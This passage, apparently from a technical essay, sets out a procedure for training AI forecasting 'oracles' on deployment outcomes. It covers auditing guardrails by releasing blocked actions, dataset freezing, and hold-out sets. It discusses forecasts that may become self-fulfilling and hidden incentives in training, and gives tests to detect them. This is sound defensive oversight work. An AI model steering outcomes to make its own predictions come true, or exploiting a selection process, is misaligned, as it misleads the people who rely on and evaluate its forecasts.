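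Random release is much riskier for a safety guardrail. A useless task only wastes some computing time when released, whereas a harmful action hurts someone or loses them money. Auditing the guardrail could also take many releases. If 60 blocked actions were released and none did harm, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of blocked actions are harmful. But the guardrail's threshold corresponds to a rate of about 0.37%, and showing with the same confidence that the real rate is lower would take about 810 harmless releases. Random release therefore makes sense for actions whose worst result is minor or reversible. For the rest, the developer needs other evidence, such as running the action in an isolated copy of the system.

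### A procedure for developers

A developer that wants to train on the results of an oracle's advice could proceed as follows.

1. **Log every question and action, including those with no outcome.** Besides the details that a lender would log, the record should show whether the system released the answer and whether anyone acted on it. If the outcome is missing, the log should give the reason: the source is late, the event was cancelled, the condition never occurred, or the guardrail blocked the action. Late outcomes can be added later, but the others need different treatment.

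2. **Randomise wherever the cost is acceptable.** The developer can draw questions at random from a fixed list so that the model does not choose them, and assign reviewers to cases at random. It can also release a small random share of low-risk blocked actions, with a limit on the total harm.

3. **Freeze the dataset before each run.** The team should set a cut-off date and decide in advance how to choose the final version of the model, using only the frozen data. Staff who make that choice should not see results from deployment. Each record should also note any earlier model that influenced whether it exists.

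4. **Hold out two sets of cases.** The first is a random sample of blocked or rejected cases whose outcomes the developer obtained, which shows how the model performs where data are normally missing. The second is a random share of forecasts that nobody reads until the outcome is known. Comparing these with the forecasts people did read shows whether reading them changes the outcomes, provided that the outcomes are visible either way. If the forecasts people read are more accurate, they may be self-fulfilling. A difference of 0.02 in the average Brier score could take about 1,600 questions in each group to detect, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

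5. **Test the whole training process for hidden incentives.** Krueger and colleagues' two small tests are a useful start, as long as the developer includes every step that selects between models. A stricter check is to train twice from the same frozen dataset with the same random seed, but replace the deployment results on the company's dashboards with invented ones the second time. If the developer ends up choosing a different model, deployment results are influencing the selection.
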